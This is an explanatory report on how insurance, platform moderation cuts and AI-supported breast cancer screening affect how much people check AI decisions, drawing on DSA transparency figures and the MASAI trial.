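The claims office can buy insurance of its own, such as a professional liability policy that pays part of what its wrong letters cost. The policy limits the office's loss if a faulty update sends out hundreds of wrong letters in one month. It also creates moral hazard, because the office still pays for all of the checking but bears only part of the loss when checking fails.

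If a policy pays a share s of the $1,000 loss from each error, the office's best review time becomes (1/α) × ln(αpL(1 − s)/c). The table uses the 1 percent model and illustrative numbers, for a case where the insurer can't see how long reviews take and the premium equals the insurer's average payout.

| Share of loss covered | Review time | Expected loss per claim | Part the insurer pays | Office's total cost, with premium | Harm to everyone |
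|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 min | $2.00 | $0 | $5.22 | $6.00 |
| 30% | 2.5 min | $2.86 | $0.86 | $5.36 | $8.57 |
| 60% | 1.4 min | $5.00 | $3.00 | $6.39 | $15.00 |
| 80% | none | $10.00 | $8.00 | $10.00 | $30.00 |

Insurance that covers 60 percent of the loss cuts review from 3.2 to 1.4 minutes and raises the expected loss from $2 to $5 a claim. For any worse model, it also cuts review by 1.8 minutes. With insurance, the office stops reviewing once p falls to 0.5 percent, rather than 0.2 percent, so the model needs to improve less before review ends.

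An insurer that expects 3.2-minute reviews will charge $1.20 a claim but pay out $3, because the insured office shortens its reviews. At renewal the insurer will probably raise the premium to $3, but the office still has no reason to return to longer reviews, since it pays $3 however long they take. It is then $1.17 a claim worse off than without insurance. It may still want the policy to cover months with unusually high losses, and it would promise longer reviews in return for a lower premium if the insurer could check that it kept the promise.

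### A premium that follows the checking

If the insurer can see the reviews and charges each office its own expected payout, cutting review from 3.2 to 1.4 minutes saves the office $1.83 in review costs but adds $1.80 to its premium and $1.20 to the losses the policy doesn't cover. The office therefore goes back to 3.2 minutes. If the premium reflected only half of the change in expected payouts, the office would review for 2.5 minutes.

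The insurer has to observe how well reviewers catch errors, not just how long they spend reviewing. If reviewers spend 3.2 minutes but lose concentration, so that α falls to 0.25, a premium based on minutes stays at $1.20 while the average payout rises to $2.68. A premium based on the catch rate in planted-error tests would rise with the payout. Planting 500 errors a month, without bonuses, would cost the office about 66 cents a claim, less than the $1.17 it stands to gain.

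This analysis builds on Ehrlich and Becker's *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), which distinguishes three ways to deal with a possible loss. Market insurance pays money if the loss happens. Self-insurance makes the loss smaller, as when the claims office runs an appeals desk that corrects a wrong refusal before the leaking roof ruins the house. Self-protection, such as review, makes the loss less likely.

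*Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* (Courbage, 2001) summarizes an earlier result that market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, but market insurance and self-protection can be complements. An appeals desk, as a form of self-insurance, and an insurance policy both improve the bad outcome, so a firm that has one needs less of the other. Self-protection costs money whether or not the loss happens, so an uninsured firm that pays for it and suffers the loss anyway ends up poorer than if it had not paid. The blog Healthcare Economist gives the algebra, in which the price of cover depends on how much effort the buyer puts into prevention.

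Insurance can raise spending on oversight if the premium reflects that oversight. Suppose a small firm has $100,000 and a 20 percent chance of losing $95,000 to a faulty model update. Testing every update would cost $4,000 in total and cut the chance to 15 percent, reducing the expected loss by $4,750. But an uninsured firm that paid for the tests and still suffered the loss would have $1,000 left instead of $5,000. A risk-averse firm that values money by its logarithm would therefore not buy the tests. If the firm instead has full insurance at a premium equal to its expected loss, testing lowers the premium from $19,000 to $14,250. After paying for the tests and the premium, the firm keeps $81,750 for certain, compared with $81,000 without testing, so it buys the tests.

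If the insurer ignored testing when it set the price, the fully insured firm would have no reason to test. The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?* quotes Ehrlich and Yong Yin making the same point in 2012. They wrote that insurance and self-protection are complements or substitutes depending on whether insurers monitor prevention and reward it with lower premiums. They thought such monitoring and rewards "rather unlikely" in typical health insurance, where everyone in a group pays a similar premium.

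### When insurers reduce harm

Large firms are usually less averse to risk than the small firm in the example. Even if their premiums track their checking perfectly, they take only as much care as they would have taken uninsured. Insurance can reduce harm further only if something else was already making firms careless. Trout builds his framework on this point. He works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI and so has an interest in the answer. He says the company did not fund the research.

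Trout calls the result a net regulatory effect if insurance brings care closer to the best level for society than markets and liability would without it. He first asks which distortions insurers could correct. These include:

- firms that can't pay for the harm they might cause, whose premiums would make them pay for part of it in advance;
- safety research that costs a lot up front and benefits competitors as much as the firm that pays for it;
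- the expectation that the government will rescue a firm or its victims;
- overconfidence and the tendency to neglect rare disasters.

Trout then asks whether insurers will correct them in practice, which depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the structure of the insurance market. Insurers can leave part of the loss with the firm, price each firm's risk separately, monitor the firm, make cover depend on safety practices, and refuse to pay if the firm breaks the terms. They can also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules. US car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Trout notes that a few insurers with most of the market can organize this kind of cooperation far more easily than millions of drivers can, but he describes it as an exception.

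Trout expects more from insurance against catastrophes than against routine accidents, especially when the victims are not customers. Firms already have some reason to take care because customers will pay more for safer products, and frequent accidents soon correct a firm's overconfidence. Neither check applies to a rare disaster that harms outsiders, and the damage may exceed what the firm owns. By this reasoning, insurance adds little to the review of ordinary household claims, where errors in letters are small and frequent and the letters go to customers. However, Trout accepts that customers impose less discipline when they can't see the risk, as in the claims office.

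Another limit of Trout's framework is that an insurer cares only about losses it has to pay for. If the law doesn't make the claims office cover its claimants' $2,000 loss, an insurer has no reason to press for the 5.4 minutes of review that would be best for everyone. Trout expects insurers to provide a minimum level of safety but not necessarily the best level, and he doubts that they will offer discounts for care well above the legal standard.

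Trout recommends requiring developers of the most capable models to buy insurance that covers only catastrophes. They would buy it from a specialized insurer, which the developers it covers could own. A developer could not rely on a pure captive, an insurer that it owns and that covers only its own risks. Trout doesn't expect this market to form without a law. He cites a study of drilling firms and their environmental risks as evidence that compulsory insurance can work.

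### What cyber insurance did

Trout also describes the opposing case, made most fully by the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz. They argue that insurers often fail to control moral hazard, cut prices to win customers, and even encourage policyholders to tick boxes or hide information. In their view, restoring some of the care that insurance removed only limits the damage. In the example, a premium that reflects half of the change in payouts lengthens reviews from 1.4 to 2.5 minutes, still short of the 3.2 minutes in an uninsured office.

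The closest precedent is cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that it did little to reduce policyholders' risk. Insurers assessed security mainly with long questionnaires that missed how firms had set up their safeguards. They based most premiums on a firm's revenue or industry, so a firm that spent more on security often paid no less. Insurers did not inspect firms more closely because they feared losing customers to less demanding competitors.

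Insurers also learned little from their own claims. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, the lawyers insurers supplied to oversee investigations sometimes didn't want a record of which safeguards had been in place, because the other side could use it in court. The same caution could discourage planted-error tests, which produce a monthly record of how many errors reviewers miss. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums, much as the insurer in the example raises its premium to $3.

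Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more favourable, arguing that nervous insurers helped make multi-factor authentication (a login that needs more than a password) standard. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require it but say that insurers often lack good evidence about which controls work best. Both accounts can be right, because insurers can find out whether a firm uses multi-factor authentication much more easily than how much effort it puts into security. A reviewer's signature is just as easy to check, so insurers are more likely to obtain signatures than evidence of close reading.

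### What insurers ask about human review

Little is public about what insurers require. In April 2026, Jonathan Hopkins of the law firm DAC Beachcroft suggested questions for application forms to a forum of the Lloyd's insurance market in London, including "Who would be checking the output and what are their qualifications?" (Hopkins 2026, *AI and Policy Wordings*). *Insuring the AI Age* (2025), by the large insurance broker WTW, gives "Is there human override?" as an example of what insurers may ask.

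Other accounts suggest that insurers' questions are becoming more detailed. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, say that underwriters, who decide whether to insure a firm and at what price, are beginning to ask for evidence of how people review AI output. Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here — and Insurers Are Learning to Write the Rules* also reports that insurers look for human oversight and audit trails. According to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*, the insurer Philadelphia Indemnity asks on an application form what share of revenue comes from AI software and services. The answer indicates how much a firm relies on AI but not how well the firm checks it.

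These questions are mostly about whether a person checks, so a firm can truthfully answer yes if the check takes 1.4 minutes or 3.2 minutes. A published discount for a higher catch rate would be much better evidence that insurers reward oversight, but no such discount is well known.

WTW says underwriters generally like having a person involved in critical decisions, partly because a failure is then likely to count as human error, which ordinary insurance readily covers. The National Law Review describes an AI note-taker that invents part of a patient's record, leading to a fatal misdiagnosis. If a doctor read the note and missed the mistake, the malpractice policy should cover the claim. Coverage is less clear if the note triggered a prescription automatically.

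This gives firms a reason to keep a reviewer, but not necessarily a useful one. Suppose the claims office has 80 percent cover that applies only if a person has looked at the claim. Without that condition, the office would stop reviewing. To meet it, the office has someone look at each claim for ten seconds. This review costs 17 cents and catches 8 percent of the errors, but its main value is that it secures cover worth $7.36 a claim.

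Application forms can still deter cuts in review. The National Law Review warns that an inaccurate description of a firm's use of AI could give the insurer grounds to cancel the policy after a serious claim. An office that declared 3.2-minute reviews and then cut them to 1.4 minutes would run that risk. Inspecting the review logs only after a large claim costs the insurer far less than monitoring every office all year.

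### Exclusions and new policies in 2026

Many older policies neither mention nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent cover. A July 2026 report by AIUC with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI estimated that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was unpriced silent cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes that report and the industry's response. Unpriced cover has the same effect as the flat premium in the example, because a firm that checks more carefully pays no less.

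Insurers have begun to withdraw this cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for US insurers. Three of its optional endorsements, which are amendments to a policy, became available in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's descriptions:

- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI.
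- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy that deals with products and completed work.

These endorsements would hardly affect the claims office, because general liability policies mostly cover injuries and damage, not mistaken professional decisions. The insurer Berkley has a much broader exclusion for several specialist kinds of liability policy. It excludes claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. The text that Hopkins reproduces uses the same phrase and also excludes claims over inadequate AI policies, procedures or training. Under such wording, a firm loses cover for failures of oversight as well as for the model's errors.

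CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and it cites reporting by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, though, and AIG has said that it has no current plans to use the one it filed. A lawyer told Jergler that it may not be clear how widely insurers are using the exclusions until policies come up for renewal. According to another National Law Review article, courts have not yet tested the new exclusions.

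Insurers have several reasons to withdraw. CSIS says they can't verify which models a firm runs or how carefully people check them. They also fear that a fault in one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. Local review should therefore be more valuable to an insurer than to any single client, because reviewers at different firms might each catch the same error in their own firm's work. A subtle fault could still get past all of them.

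A few insurers sell explicit AI cover instead. CSIS lists policies from Armilla (limits up to $25 million) and AIUC (up to $50 million), and Testudo's cover against lawsuits over generative AI. The insurer CFC added AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. CSIS also says underwriters at Beazley now ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. An AXA XL endorsement from 2024 covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that use outside services such as ChatGPT, so it would not cover an office that rents its model.

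Munich Re's aiSure pays if a model does worse than a target accuracy or error rate that the insurer and the client have agreed on. If the payment depends only on the model's errors before review, this design avoids much of the moral hazard. Suppose the error rate jumps from 1 to 10 percent, the office's cost for review and errors rises by $4.60 a claim, and the policy pays that amount. The payment doesn't change with the number of wrong letters that go out, so the office still gains by reviewing for the full 7.8 minutes. With 60 percent cover for losses, it would review for only 6.0 minutes. However, a developer that bought such a policy for its own model would have less reason to improve it.

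### What an exclusion does to checking

An exclusion returns the loss to the firm. If the claims office had 60 percent cover and loses it, its best review time rises from 1.4 to 3.2 minutes, and harm to everyone falls from $15 to $6 a claim. An exclusion encourages more checking than cover at a flat premium does, but it leaves the firm exposed to bad months.

The office will lengthen its reviews after losing cover only if it knows the cover is gone. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may narrow cover through revised definitions, application questions and small changes to forms, without one conspicuous exclusion. An office that still believes it has 60 percent cover reviews for only 1.4 minutes, even though it now bears the whole $5 loss. In many firms, one manager probably buys the insurance and another sets the review times. If the manager who sets the times never knew about the cover,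 the policy didn't shorten reviews and the exclusion won't lengthen them.

An exclusion also does little to increase prevention at a firm that can't pay for the harm, since the firm already ignores losses beyond its assets. It can even reduce prevention at a small firm that dislikes risk. The firm with $100,000 would stop testing its updates if it lost its cover, because it would want to keep the $4,000 in case the loss happened.

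Some firms may respond by using less AI instead of checking it more. CSIS argues that for many, perhaps most, American businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. The largest developers are an exception. CSIS cites reports that OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, far less than the claims it faces, and says that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Smaller firms are less able to absorb such losses. If they go back to having clerks decide cases by hand, harm may rise or fall, depending on whether the clerks make more mistakes than the model and its reviewers together.

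## What happened when online platforms replaced moderators with AI?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and TikTok have both been cutting moderators while giving more of the work to AI. Outsiders can rarely see how many people check an insurer's AI, but they can see more at large social media platforms because the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law on online services, makes platforms report on their moderators and the accuracy of their automated systems.

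AI on a platform checks what users post, but like the model in the claims office, it also makes the decisions, usually deciding alone whether to remove a post or close an account. Moderators oversee the AI by taking the cases it passes on, hearing appeals, and labelling samples of posts that the platform uses to train its systems and measure their errors. Platforms are cutting this oversight. However, moderators also do ordinary work that a machine could take over, such as judging a reported post from scratch, and headcounts don't distinguish this work from oversight.

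People could not review everything posted on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the content produced on the two platforms at hundreds of billions of pieces a quarter. Reviewing 100 billion pieces in a quarter, at ten seconds each, would take more than half a million full-time workers. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of ordinary user content in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81 percent of them automatically. The automated share was 99 percent for spam, but 15 percent for bullying and 11 percent for violence and incitement. Moderators therefore did most of the removals where a post's meaning depends on context, which is work that newer language models can now attempt.

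### Meta's plan and its employees' account

On March 19, 2026, Meta announced that it would move to more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of them. Meta promised to deploy the systems once they "consistently perform better than our current methods", according to Social Media Today. People would still make the highest-stakes decisions, such as those on reports to the police and appeals over disabled accounts. TechCrunch's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems* reports that in early tests, the new systems found twice as much sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60 percent fewer errors.

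The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarizes a Financial Times report that language models took over about half of Meta's human review requests in 2025, and that the company planned to raise that share above 90 percent for some kinds of content by the end of 2026. The models learn from past decisions by human reviewers, so having fewer reviewers will also mean fewer new examples.

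On November 25, the Guardian published anonymous accounts from several Meta employees, who described "skeleton teams" and said that some groups had shrunk by half or two-thirds. One had tried to report problems to particular moderation teams and found that the whole team was gone, according to HuffPost Greece, which retells the Guardian's report. The employees said the AI often misread context, especially outside English, and removed posts that broke no rule. Because the AI works much faster than people, each error reached more users.

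These accounts describe the worst-hit teams and give no total. The employees said Meta was letting go both low-paid contractors, such as those in Kenya, and full-time staff who had handled the more complicated cases. Cutting those full-time staff is hard to reconcile with Meta's announcement, which promised to leave such cases to people.

### Fewer mistakes than people

Meta answered that in its tests the newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and catch 10 percent more violations. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that nobody independent has verified these internal tests, and that published accounts don't explain what counted as a mistake or which languages the tests covered. The Financial Times reported that Meta had recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark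 for this work, so it is unclear which model the figures describe.

Even if both figures are right, the employees' complaints could be too. If the AI makes 13 percent fewer mistakes per decision than people did but over 15 percent more decisions, it makes more mistakes in total. The average may also hide large differences between kinds of content. If the early result of 60 percent fewer errors on solicitation still holds, the average improvement on other content must be less than 13 percent, and the AI could be worse than people on some of it.

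Meta's comparison also doesn't measure how many of the AI's errors people would catch, which is what matters for oversight. Suppose, for illustration, that people get 10 percent of difficult posts wrong. With 13 percent fewer errors, the AI would get 8.7 percent wrong, so it should do the work. But if moderators who recheck its decisions can correct half of its errors without reversing correct decisions, only 4.35 percent stay wrong. A less accurate person can still be a useful checker if they make different mistakes from the AI.

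Meta says it removes less than 0.1 percent of all content by mistake. The figure looks low partly because it is a share of everything users produce, most of which nobody would think of removing. At a rate of 0.1 percent, Meta would wrongly remove 100 million of every 100 billion pieces. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled false positives for what Meta calls "a very brief period", a small example of the speed problem that its employees described. Meta has also begun using AI to measure how much violating content remains on its platforms. If that system misses the same violations as the system that removes posts, the figures will look better than they should.

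### Counting account takedowns

The figures that news reports cite most often against Meta come from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks digital censorship, which counted 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The two figures are probably not comparable, because Infobae reports that the 657 incidents, from 44 countries, cover all platforms and that 514 of them were on Meta's. Even 514 incidents in six months is nearly five times the monthly rate of 2025.

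According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the 2025 count covered removals and severe restrictions of accounts belonging to groups concerned with gender, health and justice, and the 2024 count was 81. The rise therefore began before the March 2026 announcement, but not before language models started to take over reviews. An organization also hears of more cases as it becomes better known, and nobody has shown that the 2026 count covers the same kinds of group.

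Some of the takedowns Repro Uncensored recorded may have been correct, and AI may not have made all of them. Meta says most of the removals in Brazil, one of the countries in the count, followed valid court orders or election rules. The count is good evidence that more activists are losing accounts and reporting it, but it doesn't reliably show how often the AI makes mistakes.

Its data on appeals may be more useful. Of 296 reported appeals, only 98 had a documented response, and it isn't known whether a person wrote any of them. Human review should help most on appeals, because a removal is much more likely to be a mistake if the post's owner objects. Facebook's EU report lists 2.25 million complaints about removed posts in the first half of 2025 and 786,000 posts restored after complaints, or about 35 for every 100 complaints, although some of the restored posts date from earlier periods.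 Over the same months, Facebook and Instagram reversed only 4.1 percent of their automated actions. A firm that cut checking as the claims office does would therefore keep people on appeals longest, but Meta's employees say that it has become much harder to reach a person who can reverse a decision.

Outside bodies do some of this checking. In June 2026 the Oversight Board, the independent panel that reviews Meta's decisions, called for more effective appeals over disabled accounts, with human review of hard cases. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes under the DSA, reported more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, over half of them eligible for review (*Transparency Report*, 2026). The centre's decisions don't bind the platforms, and users have to find the errors themselves.

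### TikTok's cuts

TikTok has cut moderation jobs in several countries, as much by moving the work as by automating it. In July 2025, moderators in Berlin, backed by the union ver.di, went on strike over a plan to replace their team of about 150 with AI and outside contractors. A month later, TikTok put several hundred jobs in London at risk and said the work would move to other European offices and outside providers. Staff there were about to vote on union recognition, and the Communication Workers Union accused the company of putting profit before safety. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, complained that TikTok had given MPs no credible data to support its claim that the changes would keep users safe.

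In July 2026 TikTok announced plans to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety, the department that includes moderation. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that the company cited "the latest technological innovations" and mentioned "business partnerships", which could mean more outsourcing. TikTok had already made several rounds of cuts in Singapore.

TikTok's main evidence for its AI is that automated systems make a growing share of its removals, about 85 percent by the time of the London announcement, compared with about 80 percent a year earlier. That share is weak evidence of the AI's quality because it also rises when human moderators remove less. If the AI makes 85 removals for every 15 that people make, and the company then dismisses enough moderators to halve the human removals, the automated share rises to 92 percent although the AI is no better.

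### What the EU reports contain

The DSA reports should settle some of this, since they come out twice a year and give the number of moderators for each language. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, 2026), a study by a Danish government centre, compares the reports over time for Danish. Drecksler (2026), who writes a newsletter on online commerce, gives Meta's two most recent totals for the EU.

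| Platform and measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, Danish-speaking moderators | 27 (2023) | 11 (second half of 2025) | Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati |
| Meta, Danish-speaking moderators in the second half of 2023 | 6 (as first published) | 25 (as corrected) | Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati |
| Meta, all EU moderators | about 7,700 (March 2026) | about 5,900 (August 2026) | Drecksler |

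The second row shows a correction, not a change in staffing. Meta revised its own figure for the same six months to more than four times the original, a bigger difference than any real change in the table. A reader who compared Meta's first Danish figure with a later one could have mistaken the correction for hiring.

The third row shows a fall of 23 percent in about five months, if both totals cover the same group of moderators. Employees described cuts of half or two-thirds on some teams, which is compatible with a smaller overall fall. The label "EU moderators" is loose, because Meta also moderates some of the same languages in Latin America. Of the 7,700 moderators it counted for the second half of 2025, 2,961 speak Spanish and 1,923 speak Portuguese, together over 60 percent. Much of a cut in the total could therefore be related to Brazil or Mexico. Meta counted only three Estonian speakers,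 two Latvian speakers and one Maltese speaker.

Platforms have also counted differently since July 2025, when standard templates began to apply. The templates make platforms easier to compare with one another but harder to compare with their own past. After the change, the number of user reports that Snapchat classifies as sexual exploitation and abuse of minors dropped from about 50,000 a month to about 100. The drop is not evidence that abuse fell, because Snapchat changed how it sorts the reports.

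Meta measures accuracy with an "overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reverses. The rate was 4.1 percent for Facebook and Instagram together. For ordinary Facebook content, it ranged from 5.9 percent in Slovenian to 24.7 percent in Maltese, with English at 10.7 percent. The rate for every language is above the overall figure, probably because that figure also includes actions such as closing fake accounts, which owners seldom contest.

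Meta calls the rate only "directionally approximate", since some restored posts did break the rules and some wrongly removed posts never come back. A worse problem for studying substitution is that the rate counts an error only if somebody notices and reverses it, so a platform that makes appeals harder will report a lower rate with the same AI. The claims office had the same problem when it assumed its reviewers had found every error. Estonian, with three moderators, has one of the lowest rates at 6.4 percent, and Spanish, with almost 3,000, has one of the highest at 20.6 percent. Maltese breaks the pattern, with one moderator and the highest rate of all. Nobody can tell from these numbers alone whether the AI is better at Estonian or whether fewer of its Estonian mistakes are found.

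### Did better models cause the cuts?

The companies have a reasonable case for replacing moderators with AI. Language models handle satire and slang better than the older classifiers, which learned to spot fixed patterns. Moderating is also a harmful job. Former contractors in Kenya took legal action after describing post-traumatic stress from graphic material that they reviewed for as little as $1.50 an hour. Meta's 2025 report describes a sensible way to introduce a new system, which first runs without acting on its decisions while people check them. After launch, Meta audits random samples. If Meta still does this with enough people in every language, it knows far more about its error rate than outsiders do.

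The timing somewhat weakens the companies' account. Meta said it would switch when the new systems consistently beat its existing methods. But about half of the review requests moved to language models in 2025, before the tests Meta cites, which date from March 2026 onwards. Earlier tests may have justified the move, but Meta has published little about them.

Employees favour a different explanation, which is cost. Informants say that Meta is pushing the change mainly to help pay for its investment in AI, and that it will save billions of dollars, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta denies this and cites quality. The two motives are hard to separate even in principle, because an organization may cut review to save money when its model improves, as the claims office does. Cuts where the model had not improved would be evidence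 of a purely financial motive. The losses among staff who handled complicated cases, and the 8,000 jobs that Meta decided to shed across the company in 2026, suggest such a motive but don't prove it.

Looser rules explain part of the earlier decline. In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and relaxed several policies on speech. The Danish study cites an analysis by Digitalt Ansvar, which found that these changes cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74 percent during 2025. A platform that enforces fewer rules needs fewer moderators, whatever model it uses. But the March 2026 announcement left the rules unchanged, as EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale* notes, so looser rules can't be the whole explanation for 2026.

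It also complicates the evidence on harm. Japan Today's *Threats to U.S. lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* reports on a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress. Violent threats quadrupled from the six months before the policy change to the six months after it. Meta replied that hateful conduct had not become more prevalent during 2025. According to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, Meta had halved the amount of harmful content it removed automatically. The study may be evidence about looser enforcement, but it doesn't show AI doing a moderator's job badly, because Meta had set its AI to do less.

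The Anti-Defamation League, another advocacy group, reported 253 accounts and posts to Instagram in January and February 2026, and Instagram removed 19 of them, according to Israel National News' *New ADL report reveals*. In 20 cases Instagram replied that it lacked the capacity to review the report. The League chose and judged the items itself, so the removal rate is open to dispute, but the 20 replies came from Instagram. A firm that had cut review because its model had made it unnecessary would not usually have a backlog.

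Relocation and labour disputes are serious alternative explanations for TikTok's cuts. Moving work from Berlin or London to cheaper offices and contractors saves money however good the AI model is, and it also weakens a union. But if TikTok's count includes contractors, relocation alone shouldn't reduce the number of Danish-speaking moderators, so the fall from 27 to 11 suggests that people now review less content in Danish, or that they read it through machine translation. Snapchat and YouTube have access to similar technology, yet Snapchat has more Danish-speaking moderators per user than in 2023, and YouTube has more in total.

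Better models probably made Meta's cuts possible, and the desire to save money probably determined how fast it made them. The evidence on TikTok is too thin to rank the causes, and ranking them for either company would require internal records that neither publishes. A company may also automate before it has a better model. In March 2020, Facebook turned to automation because the pandemic had left it short of moderators, and it warned that human reviewers would not see some of the posts that users reported. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) found that three years later Facebook was still not fully reviewing everything that users flagged.

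## What do cancer screening and software review show?

Platforms publish how many moderators they employ and how many decisions they reverse, but they can't count the errors that nobody reports. Researchers have better records for breast cancer screening and software development, where they have tracked both the checking people do and some later outcomes.

### One radiologist instead of two

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. Two radiologists discuss doubtful cases and decide together whether to call the woman back for more tests. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which the second reading added 0.44 detected cancers per 1,000 women. The second reading also doubles the reading work in a specialty that is short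 of staff. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could pick out the examinations that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7 percent of the total. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above they first read the image without the software's marks, then switched on marks that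 highlighted suspicious areas. The software never cleared or recalled a woman by itself.

The results in the table come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, except the number of cancers found between screenings, which comes from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| Measure | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
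|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Joint meetings on doubtful cases | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers. The differences in recalls and false positives were small enough to be due to chance. The rate of referral to a joint meeting barely changed, though the researchers had worried that radiologists reading alone would refer more cases.

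Nobody timed the readings, but at the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, 48,444 fewer readings would save about 970 hours, or six months of one radiologist's work. The saving would be smaller if radiologists read more slowly when they knew that no colleague would read the same examination after them.

The programme dropped second readings mostly for examinations that were unlikely to show cancer. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found a cancer in one of every 14 examinations that scored 10, but in one of about 5,000 that scored 1 to 7. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues led to a similar policy of sending uncertain cases to people, but in the Swedish programme a person still read every image.

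Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the woman. Most of the extra cancers in the AI group were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that radiologists caught them early. None of the extra cancers confined to the milk ducts was of the lowest grade. Among invasive cancers, however, the lowest grade increased most, from 67 to 100, and cancers of this grade are the most likely to include some harmless ones.

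### Cancers that appear between screenings

The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. These cancers tend to be more aggressive. In earlier studies, 20 to 30 percent of them looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram, so a better reading could have caught them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported reading and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to treat AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out a rate more than 20 percent higher, so the trial narrowly met its target. Lund University announced 12 percent fewer interval cancers, but that is a difference of 11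 cases, and the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more.

Gommers and colleagues also report that screening found 80.5 percent of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the other. This measure, called sensitivity, is hard to interpret because the groups' cancer totals differ. Counting cancers found at and between screenings, the AI group had 420 and the other had 355, although random assignment should have made the true numbers almost equal. Radiologists probably found some of the 65 extra cancers years earlier than they otherwise would have, and some may have been harmless. Harmless cancers would raise the sensitivity without helping anyone, so the interval cancer rate is the safer measure. The next screening round should help to distinguish earlier detection from the detection of harmless cancers, because earlier detection now should mean fewer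 advanced cancers later.

The screening programme used fewer radiologists' readings after adding the software, and the researchers checked that safety had not suffered much. They could check this because a missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, and a cancer registry records the diagnosis even if the radiologist never learns of the mistake. The double-reading group also shows how many cancers the programme would have missed without the change. No register like the cancer registry exists for an insurer's wrong letters or Meta's wrongly deleted posts.

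The trial compared two readers without software to software with mostly one reader, so it did not measure what a second reader would have added in the AI group. The software chose the cases for double reading and also helped radiologists see suspicious areas. A programme that kept both readers and added the software might have found more cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists with AI as a third reader did better than conventional reading. Finding more cancers this way may or may not justify the cost of the second radiologist.

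### Newer software and less practised radiologists

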